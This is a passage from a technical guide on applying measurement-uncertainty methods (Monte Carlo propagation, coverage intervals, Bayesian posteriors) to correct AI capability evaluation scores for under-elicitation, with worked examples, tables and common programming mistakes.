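g(y) = [Φ((y − 40)/3) − Φ((y − 50)/3)] / 10

This density is nearly flat in the middle, at about 0.09 per point, and at 40 and 50 it falls to half the height of the original uniform density. The chance error rounds off the edges of the uniform distribution and spreads some probability beyond them. The mean is 45, and the standard deviation is √(9 + 100/12) = 4.16.

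Integrating once more gives the probability that Y lies below y:

G(y) = (3/10) [H((y − 40)/3) − H((y − 50)/3)], with H(t) = tΦ(t) + φ(t)

The table shows the values that a correct simulation should reproduce.

| Quantity | Half-normal, σ = 6 | Uniform, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 44.8 | 45.0 |
| Standard deviation | 4.70 | 4.16 |
| 2.5% point | 36.6 | 37.0 |
| 5% point | 37.8 | 38.2 |
| Median | 44.4 | 45.0 |
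| 95% point | 53.1 | 51.8 |
| 97.5% point | 55.0 | 53.0 |

With either distribution, the 95% upper limit is above the threshold of 50 points. It was 44.9 when the evaluator ignored under-elicitation.

The uniform result is symmetric around 45, even though the shortfall can go only one way. It is asymmetric only relative to the observed score of 40, with a 95% interval that extends 3 points below that score and 13 points above it. The half-normal result is asymmetric relative to the observed score and also skewed around its own mean.

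### Drawing the shortfall separately for each task

The most serious programming mistake is to draw a new shortfall for every task, which is easy to do if the program already loops over the 267 tasks to simulate a test. The program then averages 267 independent values of b, and the standard deviation of that average between trials is 3.6/√267, or 0.22 points, instead of 3.6.

The mean of Y is still 44.8, so the estimate gives no warning. But the standard deviation falls from 4.70 to 3.01, and the 95% upper limit becomes

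44.8 + 1.645 × 3.01 = 49.7 points

The evaluator would conclude that the system is below the threshold, although the correct limit is 53.1. The uniform distribution gives a limit of 49.9, which leads to the same wrong conclusion.

A weak harness lowers scores on some tasks more than others, and those differences largely average out over 267 tasks. But the evaluator doesn't know the average shortfall, which is a single number for the whole test. Drawing a shortfall independently for each task treats that average as already known to be 4.8 points, give or take about 0.2.

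The 267 shortfalls are not independent inputs in the sense of Supplement 1, because a faulty tool or a discarded memory affects many tasks at once. JCGM requires a joint distribution for such inputs, but adds that the analyst may be able to remove the dependence by rewriting the model in terms of more basic, independent quantities. Using a single b for the whole test removes the dependence in this way.

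Even a small amount of dependence matters. If the correlation between the shortfalls of any two tasks is ρ, the variance of their average is

3.6² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/267]

With ρ = 0.1, its standard deviation is already 1.16 points. A normal approximation gives an upper limit of 50.1, which is again above the threshold.

A standard deviation barely larger than u is a sign of separate draws. Another test is to rerun the program as if there were four times as many tasks, which halves u to 1.5. The correct standard deviation then falls only to 3.9, because the uncertainty about b remains, but with separate draws it falls to 1.5.

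The opposite mistake is to draw b once, before the loop over trials. Every trial then has the same shortfall, and the standard deviation is again 3. But here the mean changes by several points with each new random seed, so two runs are enough to find the error.

### Reversing the sign

The observed score X is the true score Y minus the shortfall b, plus noise, but the calculation needs Y = X + b. An evaluator who copies the first expression into the program subtracts b from a score that the shortfall has already lowered.

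Formulas from economics can cause the same confusion. *Analytic expressions for the Cumulative Distribution Function of the Composed Error Term* (2020) defines the combined error as noise minus inefficiency for a firm's production and noise plus inefficiency for its costs, because inefficiency lowers output and raises spending. The two densities are mirror images, so a formula for the production error gives the wrong tail when the evaluator needs the distribution of the measurand.

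With the sign reversed, the half-normal case has a mean of 35.2 and a 95% upper limit of 42.2. Both are too low, because adding a shortfall can't bring the mean below 40 or the upper limit below 44.9, their values when b = 0. The standard deviation can't be used to detect the mistake, because it is 4.70 with either sign.

### Scores near the top of the scale

Adding points works well in the middle of the score range. In the running example, 100 is almost nine scale units above 40, so the trials practically never give a score above 100. But suppose a system solves 95% of the 267 tasks, so that u is 1.3 points, and the evaluator uses the same half-normal shortfall. Then about 42% of the trials give a score above 100, and the 95% upper limit is 107.

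Replacing every value above 100 with 100 removes the impossible values but puts 42% of the probability on a perfect score. It also violates the condition in Supplement 1 that Y have a continuous distribution function. Discarding the impossible trials is no better, because it removes mostly large shortfalls and so changes the distribution that the evaluator chose for b. The underlying problem is that b can't be independent of X, since a system at 95 can have a shortfall of at most 5 points.

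One solution is to add the shortfall on the *log-odds* scale. If p is the share of tasks solved, the log-odds are

L = ln(p/(1 − p))

They are zero at 50% and have no upper or lower limit. The evaluator draws L from a normal distribution, adds a non-negative shortfall β, and converts the result back to points:

Y = 100 / (1 + exp(−(L + β)))

The result always lies between 0 and 100. Adding β multiplies the odds of success by exp(β), which changes the score a lot in the middle of the scale and very little near its ends.

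Dividing a small uncertainty in points by 100p(1 − p) converts it to log-odds. At 40 points this divisor is 24, so u = 3 becomes 0.125 and σ = 6 becomes 0.25. The centre for L is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405. The results barely differ from the simple addition. The 95% upper limit is 53.6 instead of 53.1, and the 97.5% point is 55.5 instead of 55.0.

For a score of 95 points, the centre is 2.94 and the standard uncertainty is 0.28. With the same scale of 0.25 for β, the upper limit is 97.5 points instead of 107. An average β of 0.2 adds 4.9 points to a score of 40 but only 0.9 to a score of 95.

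The evaluator has to convert the evidence about shortfalls in the same way. For example, better elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified from 33% to 62.2%. That is a gain of 29 points, or 1.21 on the log-odds scale, which means the odds of success were multiplied by 3.3. The program should also convert each trial back to points before taking the mean, because converting the mean of the log-odds gives a slightly different answer.

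The log-odds scale assumes that better elicitation multiplies the odds by a similar factor at every level of ability. This assumption fails if some tasks have faulty tests that reject every correct solution, because the highest possible score is then below 100. A system that solved all of the tasks, or none, would have infinite log-odds, so the evaluator would need another distribution for X, such as a beta distribution for the share solved.

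### When the normal approximation fails

The GUM's standard procedure could also combine X and b, using only their means and standard deviations. For a simple sum, the resulting mean of 44.8 and standard deviation of 4.70 are exact. The interval is approximate because the procedure calculates it by treating Y as normal.

A normal distribution is often a good approximation for a sum of many independent inputs of similar size, even if none of them is normal. JCGM warns that this approximation may not be valid when one non-normal input dominates. Supplement 1 demonstrates this with the sum of four uniform inputs centred on zero. When each has a standard deviation of 1, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of ±3.92, close to the exact ±3.88. When one has a standard deviation of 10 and the other three still have 1, the approximation gives ±19.9, but the Monte Carlo result is ±17.0.

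In the running example, the half-normal shortfall contributes 13.1 of the total variance of 22.1, or 59%. The table compares the two methods for this example and for a case with σ = 12, in which the shortfall contributes 85%.

| Shortfall | 95% interval, normal approximation | 95% interval, exact |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0 to 10 | 36.8 to 53.2 | 37.0 to 53.0 |
| Half-normal, σ = 6 | 35.6 to 54.0 | 36.6 to 55.0 |
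| Half-normal, σ = 12 | 34.2 to 64.9 | 37.7 to 67.7 |

With a half-normal shortfall, both ends of the approximate interval are too low because a symmetric curve can't match the longer right tail. The approximate interval for σ = 12 is also slightly too long. The upper end is too low even after the evaluator corrects the estimate for under-elicitation.

JCGM recommends running both methods and accepting the normal approximation only if each end of its interval agrees with the Monte Carlo result to within the tolerance. In the half-normal case with σ = 6, both ends differ by about 1 point, which exceeds even a tolerance of 0.5. The uniform case differs by 0.16, so it passes if the evaluator needs only one significant digit of the standard uncertainty and fails if they need two.

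## Reading an interval from a lopsided result

The simulation gives a whole distribution for the measurand, but most readers want an interval, and many different intervals hold 95% of the same distribution. In Supplement 1, JCGM describes all of them with one rule. Let G be the distribution function of Y and p the coverage probability. The analyst chooses how much probability q to leave below the interval, which can be anything from 0 to 1 − p. The interval then runs from

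G⁻¹(q) to G⁻¹(q + p)

where G⁻¹(q) is the value that Y lies below with probability q. For a 95% interval, q can be anywhere from 0 to 5%, and the rest of the 5% lies above the interval.

### The choices for the half-normal shortfall

The table applies this rule to the running example with a half-normal shortfall of scale 6.

| Choice | Lower end | Upper end | Probability below | Probability above |
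|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistically symmetric interval | 36.6 | 55.0 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Shortest interval | 36.1 | 54.3 | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| One-sided upper limit | none | 53.1 | 0% | 5% |
| One-sided lower limit | 37.8 | none | 5% | 0% |

The *probabilistically symmetric interval* leaves equal probability beyond each end, but its ends need not be equally far from the estimate. Here it extends 8.2 points below the mean of 44.8 and 10.2 points above it.

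The *shortest interval* is the narrowest one that holds 95% of the probability. If the distribution has a single peak, the density is the same at both ends of this interval. The symmetric interval has a density of 0.016 per point at its lower end, 36.6, but only 0.010 at its upper end, 55.0. Moving it down slightly therefore gains more probability at the bottom than it loses at the top, so a shorter interval can hold 95%. The densities are equal, at about 0.012, when the interval runs from 36.1 to 54.3.

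When a distribution has a single peak, the shortest interval always contains that peak, which is the most probable value of the measurand. In this example the peak is at 43.6 points, and both intervals contain it.

A one-sided 95% limit puts the entire 5% on one side. Anyone who needs only an upper limit should use 53.1 rather than 55.0, the upper end of the two-sided interval. The measurand lies below 55.0 with a probability of 97.5%, so calling 55.0 a 95% upper limit would overstate the uncertainty.

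### Finding the shortest interval

The ends of the symmetric interval are at fixed positions in the sorted list of trials, but the shortest interval requires a search. With a million trials, any two values that are 950,000 positions apart form a 95% interval. There are 50,000 such pairs, and the program keeps the closest one:

```
best = 1
for r = 1 to 50000:
    if y[r + 950000] - y[r] < y[best + 950000] - y[best]:
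        best = r
low_short  = y[best]
high_short = y[best + 950000]
```

Picking the shortest of many intervals whose lengths vary randomly makes the result slightly too short. JCGM tested this with 100,000 draws from a uniform distribution, repeated 1,000 times. The intervals held an average of 94.92% of the probability instead of 95%, which is close enough for most purposes.

The ends of the shortest interval also vary more between runs than those of the symmetric interval. Near the minimum length, moving both ends by 0.16 points lengthens the interval by only about 0.01 points, so small random differences in the simulation can decide which pair of ends is closest together. An analyst who has a formula for the distribution can avoid this problem by searching over q directly.

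### More probability in the long tail

The shortest interval saves length by leaving out more of the long tail. In the running example, it is 18.2 points long, only 1% shorter than the 18.4-point symmetric interval, but the probability above it is nearly twice the probability below it.

The effect is larger for more skewed distributions. JCGM gives an example in which the shortest 95% interval leaves 0.6% of the distribution below it and 4.4% above it. That interval is 1.69 units long, compared with 1.76 for the symmetric interval.

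In the running example, the imbalance grows as the chance error shrinks. With four times as many tasks, u would fall to 1.5 points, and the shortest interval would leave about 3.9% above it. With no chance error, the measurand could not lie below the observed score, and the density would be highest at 40 and fall from there. The shortest interval would then run from 40 to 51.8 and leave all 5% above it, so its upper end would equal the one-sided 95% limit.

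In that case, the symmetric interval would run from 40.2 to 53.4, which excludes a shortfall of zero even though zero is the most probable value under the half-normal.

*Coverage Interval as a Measure of Uncertainty of Measurement* (Otomański and Fotowicz, 2011) compares the shortest and symmetric intervals for the square of a standard normal variable. Its distribution has the same shape as that of the correction for a height gauge that can lean within only one plane. From 10,000 draws, the shortest interval was 3.839 long and the symmetric one was 5.062, over 30% longer. The shortest interval started practically at zero, so almost all of the excluded probability was above it.

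The shortest interval suits a reader who wants to know where the measurand is most likely to be. It suits a safety evaluation less well if the main concern is that a system may be more capable than its score suggests, because the interval leaves out more of those cases.

### The lower end also rises

Under-elicitation can only lower a score, and allowing for it raises both ends of the interval in this calculation. Without a shortfall, the 95% interval is 40 ± 5.9, or 34.1 to 45.9. With the half-normal shortfall, the symmetric interval is 36.6 to 55.0. The upper end rises by about 9 points and the lower end by 2.5.

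The lower end rises because adding a non-negative shortfall makes low values of the measurand less likely. The measurand can lie below 34.1 only if chance raised the observed score by more than 5.9 points plus any shortfall. Allowing for a shortfall therefore reduces the probability that the measurand lies below 34.1 from 2.5% to about 0.4%.

This reasoning is correct if the distribution for b accurately describes what the evaluator knows, but it has the odd consequence that an evaluator who knows less about the quality of the elicitation makes a stronger claim about the system's minimum ability. Doubling the half-normal's scale to 12 points raises the lower end to 37.7. A uniform distribution from 0 to 60, the widest range that a score of 40 allows, raises it to 40.6, which is above the observed score.

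This is because a wide distribution gives little probability to small shortfalls. Using one means assuming that the shortfall is probably large, not just that its size is unknown. If the elicitation was complete, b is zero and the original normal distribution applies, so the probability that the measurand lies below 36.6 is 13%, not 2.5%.

A more cautious evaluator can leave the lower end at 34.1 and raise only the upper end, giving an interval from 34.1 to 55.0. Like the earlier one-sided limit of 35.1, this lower end stays valid however large the shortfall is, as long as nothing inflated the score.

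This interval is 20.9 points long, 2.5 points longer than the symmetric one. Under the half-normal model, it holds about 97.1% of the probability, more than the stated 95%. The evaluator could get exactly 95% by keeping the lower end and reducing the upper end to 53.4. That fits JCGM's rule with q at about 0.4%, but it leaves 4.6% of the probability above the interval.

Keeping the lower end at 34.1 is reasonable if the evaluator trusts the direction of the error more than the distribution chosen for its size. The drawback is small here because most of the interval's length is above the score. But the lower end then leaves out anything the evaluator knew about the size of the shortfall, which matters to a reader interested in the system's minimum ability. If earlier tests of similar systems had consistently shown gaps of at least 5 points, a lower end of 34.1 would be needlessly low.

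### Two meanings of "asymmetric"

An interval can be asymmetric about the observed score or about the corrected estimate. The table shows how far each 95% interval extends below and above these two values. The last row assumes the evaluator knows the shortfall is exactly 5 points.

| Shortfall | 95% interval | About the score of 40 | About the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-normal, σ = 6 | 36.6 to 55.0 | −3.4, +15.0 | −8.2, +10.2 |
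| Uniform, 0 to 10 | 37.0 to 53.0 | −3.0, +13.0 | −8.0, +8.0 |
| Exactly 5 points | 39.1 to 50.9 | −0.9, +10.9 | −5.9, +5.9 |

Intervals are asymmetric around the score mainly because of the correction, which has this effect even if the shortfall is known exactly. Only the half-normal interval is also asymmetric around the corrected estimate, because it comes from a skewed distribution.

An evaluator who uses the uniform distribution can therefore report 45 ± 8 points. The shortest and the probabilistically symmetric intervals are the same because the distribution is symmetric. If the evaluator wants to keep 40 as the published score, they can report the same interval as 40 with +13 and −3. Both forms are legitimate, since JCGM notes in its vocabulary of metrology that a coverage interval need not be centred on the measured value.

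Particle physicists often publish results with unequal plus and minus errors. Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev (2024), in *Asymmetric Errors*, cite a measurement of the Higgs boson's width as 3.2 MeV with errors of +2.4 and −1.7. They point out that such figures can describe either the readings an instrument would produce for a given true value or the true values consistent with a given reading. The direction of the asymmetry depends on which they describe.

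Their example is a device that reads too low half of the time, usually by a little, and too high the other half, often by a lot. The errors follow half-normal distributions, with a scale of 1 for low readings and 5 for high ones, so the device's readings have errors of +5 and −1. But when a reading is far too high, the true value is far below it. If the device reads 11.7, the interval for the true value is therefore 11.7 with errors of +1 and −5.

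The same reversal occurs with AI scores. Under-elicitation gives the distribution of possible scores a long tail towards low values, so the interval for the system's ability extends further above the observed score than below it. An evaluator who copies the plus and minus errors from the score distribution into that interval would make it longer on the wrong side.

Barlow and colleagues also note that a quoted error is ambiguous, since it may be a standard deviation or the distance to the end of a central 68% interval. The two are equal for a normal distribution but not in general. In the half-normal case, the standard deviation is 4.7 points, while the central 68% interval runs from 40.2 to 49.5. Its ends are 4.6 points below the mean and 4.7 above it, but about 4.2 below the median and 5.1 above it, so the errors also depend on which central value the evaluator reports.

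### A symmetric interval with impossible values

An asymmetric interval is needed when the estimate is close to a physical limit. JCGM shows this with the calibration of a microwave power meter. An engineer connects the meter and a reference meter in turn to the same signal generator and compares the power they absorb. A meter that reflects part of the signal absorbs less power, so reflection is a one-sided effect.

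If the reference meter and the generator reflect nothing, the fraction of power lost is

δY = X₁² + X₂²

where X₁ and X₂ are the two components of the meter's reflection coefficient. The loss can't be negative. Suppose the best estimate of both components is zero, each has a standard uncertainty of 0.005, and their errors are independent and normal.

As with the height gauge, the GUM's standard formula wrongly gives a loss of zero with no uncertainty. Adding higher-order terms to the formula corrects the standard uncertainty to 50 × 10⁻⁶, but the estimate stays at zero. Assuming a normal distribution then gives a 95% interval of ±98 × 10⁻⁶. Half of that distribution lies below zero, even though the loss can't be negative.

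The exact distribution is exponential, with a mean and standard deviation of 50 × 10⁻⁶. The correction for a height gauge that can lean in any direction has the same type of distribution. The Monte Carlo method gives a shortest 95% interval from 0 to 150 × 10⁻⁶, with 5% of the probability above it and none below.

The GUM interval includes impossible negative values and ends too low on the positive side. Under the exact distribution, losses above 98 × 10⁻⁶ have a 14% probability, so the nominal 95% interval covers only 86%. Cutting off the negative part would remove the impossible values but would not correct the upper end.

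JCGM repeated the calculation with larger estimates for X₁ and kept the estimate for X₂ at zero. The table gives the results in millionths. The GUM column uses the version with higher-order terms.

| Estimate of X₁ | Loss, GUM | Loss, Monte Carlo | 95% interval, GUM | Shortest 95% interval, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | −98 to 98 | 0 to 150 |
| 0.010 | 100 | 150 | −119 to 319 | 0 to 367 |
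| 0.050 | 2,500 | 2,551 | 1,515 to 3,485 | 1,590 to 3,543 |

The GUM estimate is about 50 millionths too low in every row. When the reflection is large, the error is a tenth of the standard uncertainty, and the two intervals are similar. When the reflection is close to zero, the error is as large as the standard uncertainty.

Engineers want meters with very little reflection, so an estimate of zero is the central case in practice. JCGM warns that someone could test GUM software on meters with larger reflections, find nothing wrong, and later rely on invalid results for meters with smaller reflections. When the estimate of X₁ is exactly zero, the simplest version of the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, which looks suspicious. At 0.010 it gives a plausible 100 millionths, so the user gets no warning.

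The running example is less extreme because chance error can put the measurand on either side of the observed score. It comes closest to the extreme case when the test is very large, because u is then small and a symmetric interval around the score would assign half its probability to negative shortfalls.

### Known bias left uncorrected

The examples so far apply a correction and then calculate an interval. In *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997) propose a method for a known bias that is impractical to correct. For example, a factory may take too many measurements to adjust each one by hand, or the operator may be unable to change the instrument's software. They strongly recommend correcting the bias whenever possible.

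Let y be the measured value and δ the estimated bias, which is positive if the instrument reads high. Let U be the *expanded uncertainty*, the half-width of the symmetric interval that would apply after a correction. It equals k times the combined standard uncertainty, where k is a *coverage factor*, often 2, and the standard uncertainty includes the uncertainty of the bias itself. The corrected interval is y − δ ± U. Measured from the uncorrected value y, its two arms are

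U₊ = U − δ above y, and U₋ = U + δ below y

If the bias is larger than U, one of these is negative and y lies outside the interval. To avoid confusing users, Phillips and colleagues replace a negative value with zero. The interval then always includes y, but it is longer than necessary.

One of their numerical cases is a machine that inspects parts about 100 mm long. Someone measures a reference standard 15 times and gets an average 4.0 µm below its known length, so δ is −4.0 µm. The readings have a standard deviation of 3.0 µm, the reference has a standard uncertainty of 1.5 µm, and all other sources together contribute 5.0 µm. The combined standard uncertainty is

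√(5.0² + 3.0²/15 + 1.5²) ≈ 5.3 µm

With k = 2, U is 10.6 µm, so a part's length is reported as the measured value with limits of +14.6 and −6.6 µm. The machine reads low, as does an AI test that under-elicits, so the interval extends further above the measured value than below it.

The two arms don't scale in proportion to the coverage factor. They are 9.3 and 1.3 µm with k = 1 and 14.6 and 6.6 µm with k = 2, whereas doubling the first pair would give 18.6 and 2.6 µm. To use a different coverage factor, a reader has to recalculate the arms from the standard uncertainty and the bias, so Phillips and colleagues require a report to state both.

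They compared their method with two ways of treating the bias as if it were a random error. Both leave the result uncorrected and widen its interval equally on both sides:

- k√(u² + δ²) adds the squared bias to the variance before multiplying by k.
- √(k²u² + δ²) adds the squared bias after multiplying by k.

For k = 2 and a bias twice the standard uncertainty, the proposed asymmetric interval keeps its intended coverage of about 95%. The first symmetric formula gives a much too long interval with nearly 100% coverage, and the second gives less than 80% coverage.

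In the running example, suppose the evaluator knows that the shortfall is 8 points, so δ is −8, and U is 5.9. The upper arm is 13.9 points and the lower arm would be −2.1, giving a corrected interval of 42.1 to 53.9. The rule against negative values sets the lower arm to zero, which extends the interval down to 40. Like the cautious interval from 34.1 to 55.0, the resulting interval is deliberately less precise at the lower end.

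The method is less suitable when the shortfall is uncertain and skewed. For the half-normal shortfall and a coverage factor of 1.96, the upper arm is 14.0 points and the lower arm is 4.4. Measured from 40, these arms give the same interval as the normal approximation centered on 44.8, which is 35.6 to 54.0. Both ends are still about a point too low.

An AI evaluator also has less reason than a factory to leave a known bias uncorrected, since adding 4.8 to a single score is easy. The method is still useful for leaderboards and other places where the published figure must be the observed score.

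### What to report

JCGM lists five things to report after propagating distributions:

- the estimate of the measurand
- its standard uncertainty
- the coverage probability
- both ends of the interval
- other relevant information, such as whether the interval is probabilistically symmetric or the shortest

One or two significant digits are usually enough for the standard uncertainty, and the estimate and the interval's endpoints should have the same number of decimal places as it does. In JCGM's example, the estimate is 1.024 V, the standard uncertainty is 0.028 V, and the shortest 95% interval is 0.983 to 1.088 V.

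Van der Veen and Nieuwenkamp (2019), in *Revision of ISO 19229 to support the certification of calibration gases*, explain why reporting an interval doesn't make the standard uncertainty redundant. ISO 19229 is an international standard for analysing the purity of gases, where the amount of an impurity is often close to zero. Some laboratories report the distances from the estimate to the ends of an interval as U₋ and U₊. If the interval is symmetric, a reader can divide its half-width by the coverage factor to get the standard uncertainty. This doesn't work for an asymmetric interval because it has no single coverage factor.

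Dividing the interval's full length by 2 × 1.96 can give the wrong standard uncertainty. For the microwave loss, whose interval runs from 0 to 150 millionths, it gives 38 millionths instead of 50. For the running example it happens to give the correct 4.7 points, but a reader can't know that. The revised standard therefore requires laboratories to state the estimate, the standard uncertainty and both ends of the interval whenever the interval is asymmetric.

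The mean is just as important if someone will use the result in another calculation. D'Agostini (2004), in *Asymmetric Uncertainties*, gives an example of two independent quantities with the same skewed triangular distribution. Each has a most probable value of 0.50 and a 68% interval that extends 0.22 above it and 0.66 below it. Adding the most probable values gives 1.00, but each quantity has a mean of 0.17, so the mean of the sum is 0.34. For ten such quantities, adding the most probable values gives 5.0, while the mean of the sum is 1.7.

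This happens because most probable values generally don't add the way means do. The interval ends of independent quantities don't add either, although their variances do. D'Agostini therefore recommends always reporting the mean and standard deviation, along with the shape of the distribution if it is asymmetric. Someone who averages several AI scores reported as "40, +15.0, −3.4" would likewise get 40 and lose the 4.8-point correction.

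The mean and standard deviation alone don't preserve the skew. For impurity levels close to zero, the revised ISO 19229 uses a beta distribution, which can't go below 0 or above 1. It calculates the distribution's two parameters from the estimate and the standard uncertainty. Van der Veen and Nieuwenkamp show that for an estimate of 300 parts per billion and a standard uncertainty of 240 parts per billion, a normal distribution gives a 95% interval from −170 to 770, while the beta distribution gives 23 to 920.

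The same method gives an interval of about 35.7 to 54.1 for the running example, almost the same as the normal approximation. The beta distribution corrects for the limits of the scale, but a score of 45 is far from both. The beta distribution contains no information about the half-normal shortfall, so the evaluator has to report the half-normal distribution separately.

A full report of the running example could be:

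The observed score is 40 points (107 of 267 tasks), with a standard uncertainty of 3 points from chance variation. We assume that the shortfall from under-elicitation follows a half-normal distribution with a scale of 6 points. The estimated score with full elicitation is then 44.8 points, with a standard uncertainty of 4.7 points. The probabilistically symmetric 95% interval is 36.6 to 55.0 points, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is 53.1 points.

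Readers who disagree about the shortfall can use the first two lines to redo the calculation with their own distribution for it. Before seeing the results, the evaluator should also decide which type of interval to report. Otherwise the evaluator could choose among upper ends of 53.1, 54.3 and 55.0 based on which one fell on the preferred side of a threshold.

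## Doing the same with a Bayesian posterior

The Monte Carlo calculation starts from the observed score and adds a shortfall to it. A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior distribution for the measurand and updates it with the score to get the *posterior* distribution. With one prior the two calculations give the same result, but the Bayesian one can also use other information about the system or the shortfall.

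### The posterior formula

The *likelihood* is the probability density of the observed score x for given values of the measurand and the shortfall. In the measurement model, x is normal with mean y − b and standard deviation u. Since the evaluator doesn't know b, the calculation averages the likelihood over the shortfall distribution p(b). If π(y) is the prior for the measurand, and b is independent of Y before the test, the posterior is

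p(y | x) ∝ π(y) ∫₀^∞ φ((x − y + b)/u) p(b) db

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing by the total area gives the density itself.

*Uncertainties due to imperfect knowledge of systematic effects* (D'Agostini and Raso, 2000) derives the general form of this average for physics experiments. In its example, an instrument's unknown offset has a normal distribution around zero. The result stays centred on the observed value, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties. Physicists had long used this formula as a working rule, and the paper shows that it follows from probability theory under stated conditions. Replacing the normal offset with a half-normal one moves the centre and produces the skew-normal distribution of the running example.

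### A flat prior gives the Monte Carlo result

A flat prior gives every value of the measurand the same density, so π(y) drops out of the formula. Because φ is symmetric, φ((x − y + b)/u) is proportional to the density of X at y − b. The remaining integral is therefore the density of X + b, the sum that the Monte Carlo program samples. This holds for any shortfall distribution, so the half-normal estimate of 44.8 points and upper limit of 53.1 are also Bayesian results.

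D'Agostini and Raso write that an analyst can either average over the systematic effect or express the measurand as a function of uncertain inputs and propagate their distributions. They consider the second method convenient for Monte Carlo work.

An evaluator who runs the Monte Carlo program therefore treats measurands of 5, 45 and 95 points as equally plausible before the test. A flat prior over all numbers has an infinite total area, but a uniform prior from 0 to 100 gives practically the same posterior here.

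### Adding prior knowledge about the system

Suppose that results for similar systems lead the evaluator to a normal prior for the measurand with mean 45 and standard deviation 10. For a given shortfall b, the evaluator then expects a score of 45 − b, with a variance of 10² + 3² = 109. Combining this with the half-normal distribution gives the posterior for the shortfall:

p(b | x) ∝ exp(−(b − 5)²/(2 × 109)) exp(−b²/(2 × 36)), for b ≥ 0

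Completing the square turns this into a normal distribution with mean 1.24 and standard deviation 5.20, truncated at zero. The mean after truncation is 4.6 points, compared with 4.8 before the test.

For a given b, the best estimate of the measurand is a weighted average of the prior mean, 45, and the corrected score, 40 + b. The weights are 9/109 and 100/109. Using the mean shortfall gives

(9/109) × 45 + (100/109) × (40 + 4.6) ≈ 44.7 points

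The estimate barely changes because the prior mean is close to the earlier estimate of 44.8. The standard deviation falls from 4.7 to 4.2, and the one-sided 95% upper limit falls from 53.1 to 52.1, which is still above the threshold.

The evaluator can get the same posterior from the existing Monte Carlo draws by giving each draw y a weight of exp(−(y − 45)²/200) and then taking the weighted mean and percentiles. This technique is called *importance sampling*. Gustafson and McCandless (2010) use it in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* to turn a Monte Carlo analysis into a Bayesian one.

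### Why the score cannot reveal the shortfall

The likelihood depends on the measurand and the shortfall only through their difference. A score of 40 is as probable for a system with a measurand of 40 and no shortfall as for one with a measurand of 50 and a shortfall of 10. Statisticians say that such data do not *identify* the shortfall.

With a flat prior for the measurand, the posterior for b is the same as its prior. The mean of b moved in the worked case, by 0.2 points, only because the prior for Y favoured values near 45. A stronger prior, with mean 60 and standard deviation 5, raises the mean shortfall to 10.4 points and the estimate of the measurand to 52.9, although the score is still 40. The evaluator has then inferred poor elicitation from a disappointing score. If the system is weaker than expected, that inference is wrong, and the evaluator could not tell from the score.

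More test tasks don't help much either. The table shows the standard deviation of the measurand, in points, as the test grows, with the score held at 40.

| Tasks | u | Flat prior | Prior with mean 45, standard deviation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 267 | 3.0 | 4.70 | 4.22 |
| 1,068 | 1.5 | 3.92 | 3.60 |
| 26,700 | 0.3 | 3.63 | 3.36 |
| No limit | 0 | 3.62 | 3.35 |

A hundred times as many tasks reduce u by 90% but the total uncertainty by only about a fifth.

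Knowing the direction of an error helps little if its size is unknown. *Adjustment for unmeasured confounding through informative priors for the confounder-outcome relation* makes a similar point about *confounding*, in which a third variable distorts the apparent link between a cause and an effect. In its simulations, correct priors removed more of the bias when they were more precise, and a prior that specifies only the direction of a relation is imprecise.

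### Scores near a limit and non-linear scales

A score close to the top of the scale does carry some information about the shortfall. One example is the system that solves 95% of its tasks, with u = 1.3 points and the same half-normal shortfall. A uniform prior from 0 to 100 rules out measurands above 100, so the posterior is the Monte Carlo result with every trial above 100 discarded. This lowers the mean shortfall from 4.8 points to 2.4.

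Discarding trials is a mistake in a plain Monte Carlo calculation, but it is legitimate in a Bayesian analysis if the evaluator believed beforehand that poor elicitation lowers a near-perfect system's score by as many points as a mediocre one's. Few evaluators would believe that, so the log-odds model is still better near the limit.

On a non-linear scale such as log-odds, the evaluator also has to decide whether the prior is flat on that scale or on points. The Monte Carlo calculation in log-odds corresponds to a flat prior on log-odds, which gives more weight to scores near 0 and 100 than a flat prior on points does. Switching to a flat prior on points raises the estimate by about 0.1 points for a score of 40 and lowers it by about 0.4 for a score of 95.

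### Learning the shortfall from paired runs

To learn about b, the evaluator needs data in which the quality of elicitation varies. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research*, a review of software tools, notes that health researchers usually get this kind of information from external sources such as validation studies, which check an error-prone measurement against a better one. In an example from *Advice on better utilization of validation data to adjust odds ratios*, breast cancer patients and healthy controls reported whether they had ever worked night shifts, and researchers checked their answers against payroll records. The records showed that 58 patients and 464 controls had worked night shifts. Of these, 50 patients (86%) and 374 controls (81%) reported it.

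An AI evaluator can do something similar by running the same tasks under weak and strong elicitation. This is most useful when strong elicitation is too expensive for the whole test. Suppose the evaluator runs 120 additional tasks both ways. The strong set-up solves 18 tasks that the weak one fails, and the weak one solves 6 that the strong one fails. The measured gap d is

d = (18 − 6)/120 = 10 points

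Each task contributes +1, 0 or −1 to this difference, and its standard uncertainty is

u_d = √((24/120 − 0.10²)/120) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 points

Two separate sets of 120 tasks would give about 6.4 points, because differences in task difficulty would no longer cancel.

If the strong set-up draws out the system's full ability, d is a direct measurement of b. With a flat prior for the measurand, the posterior for the shortfall is

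p(b | x, d) ∝ p(b) exp(−(d − b)²/(2u_d²))

The table applies this to the running example. For simplicity, it uses only the differences and ignores the information about X in the additional weak runs. The last row assumes a larger sample with the same proportions of successes and failures.

| Paired tasks | Measured gap | Mean shortfall | Standard deviation of shortfall | Estimate of measurand | Standard deviation of measurand |
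|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 4.8 | 3.6 | 44.8 | 4.7 |
| 120 | 10, u_d = 4.0 | 7.1 | 3.2 | 47.1 | 4.4 |
| 400 | 10, u_d = 2.2 | 8.8 | 2.0 | 48.8 | 3.6 |

Unlike extra tasks under weak elicitation, paired tasks reduce the uncertainty about the shortfall, but they don't necessarily lower the upper limit. With 400 pairs, the limit rises from 53.1 to 54.8 because the measured gap is larger than the evaluator had expected.

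### When the strong condition also falls short

The strong set-up may still miss part of the system's ability. The shortfall then has two components:

b = g + r

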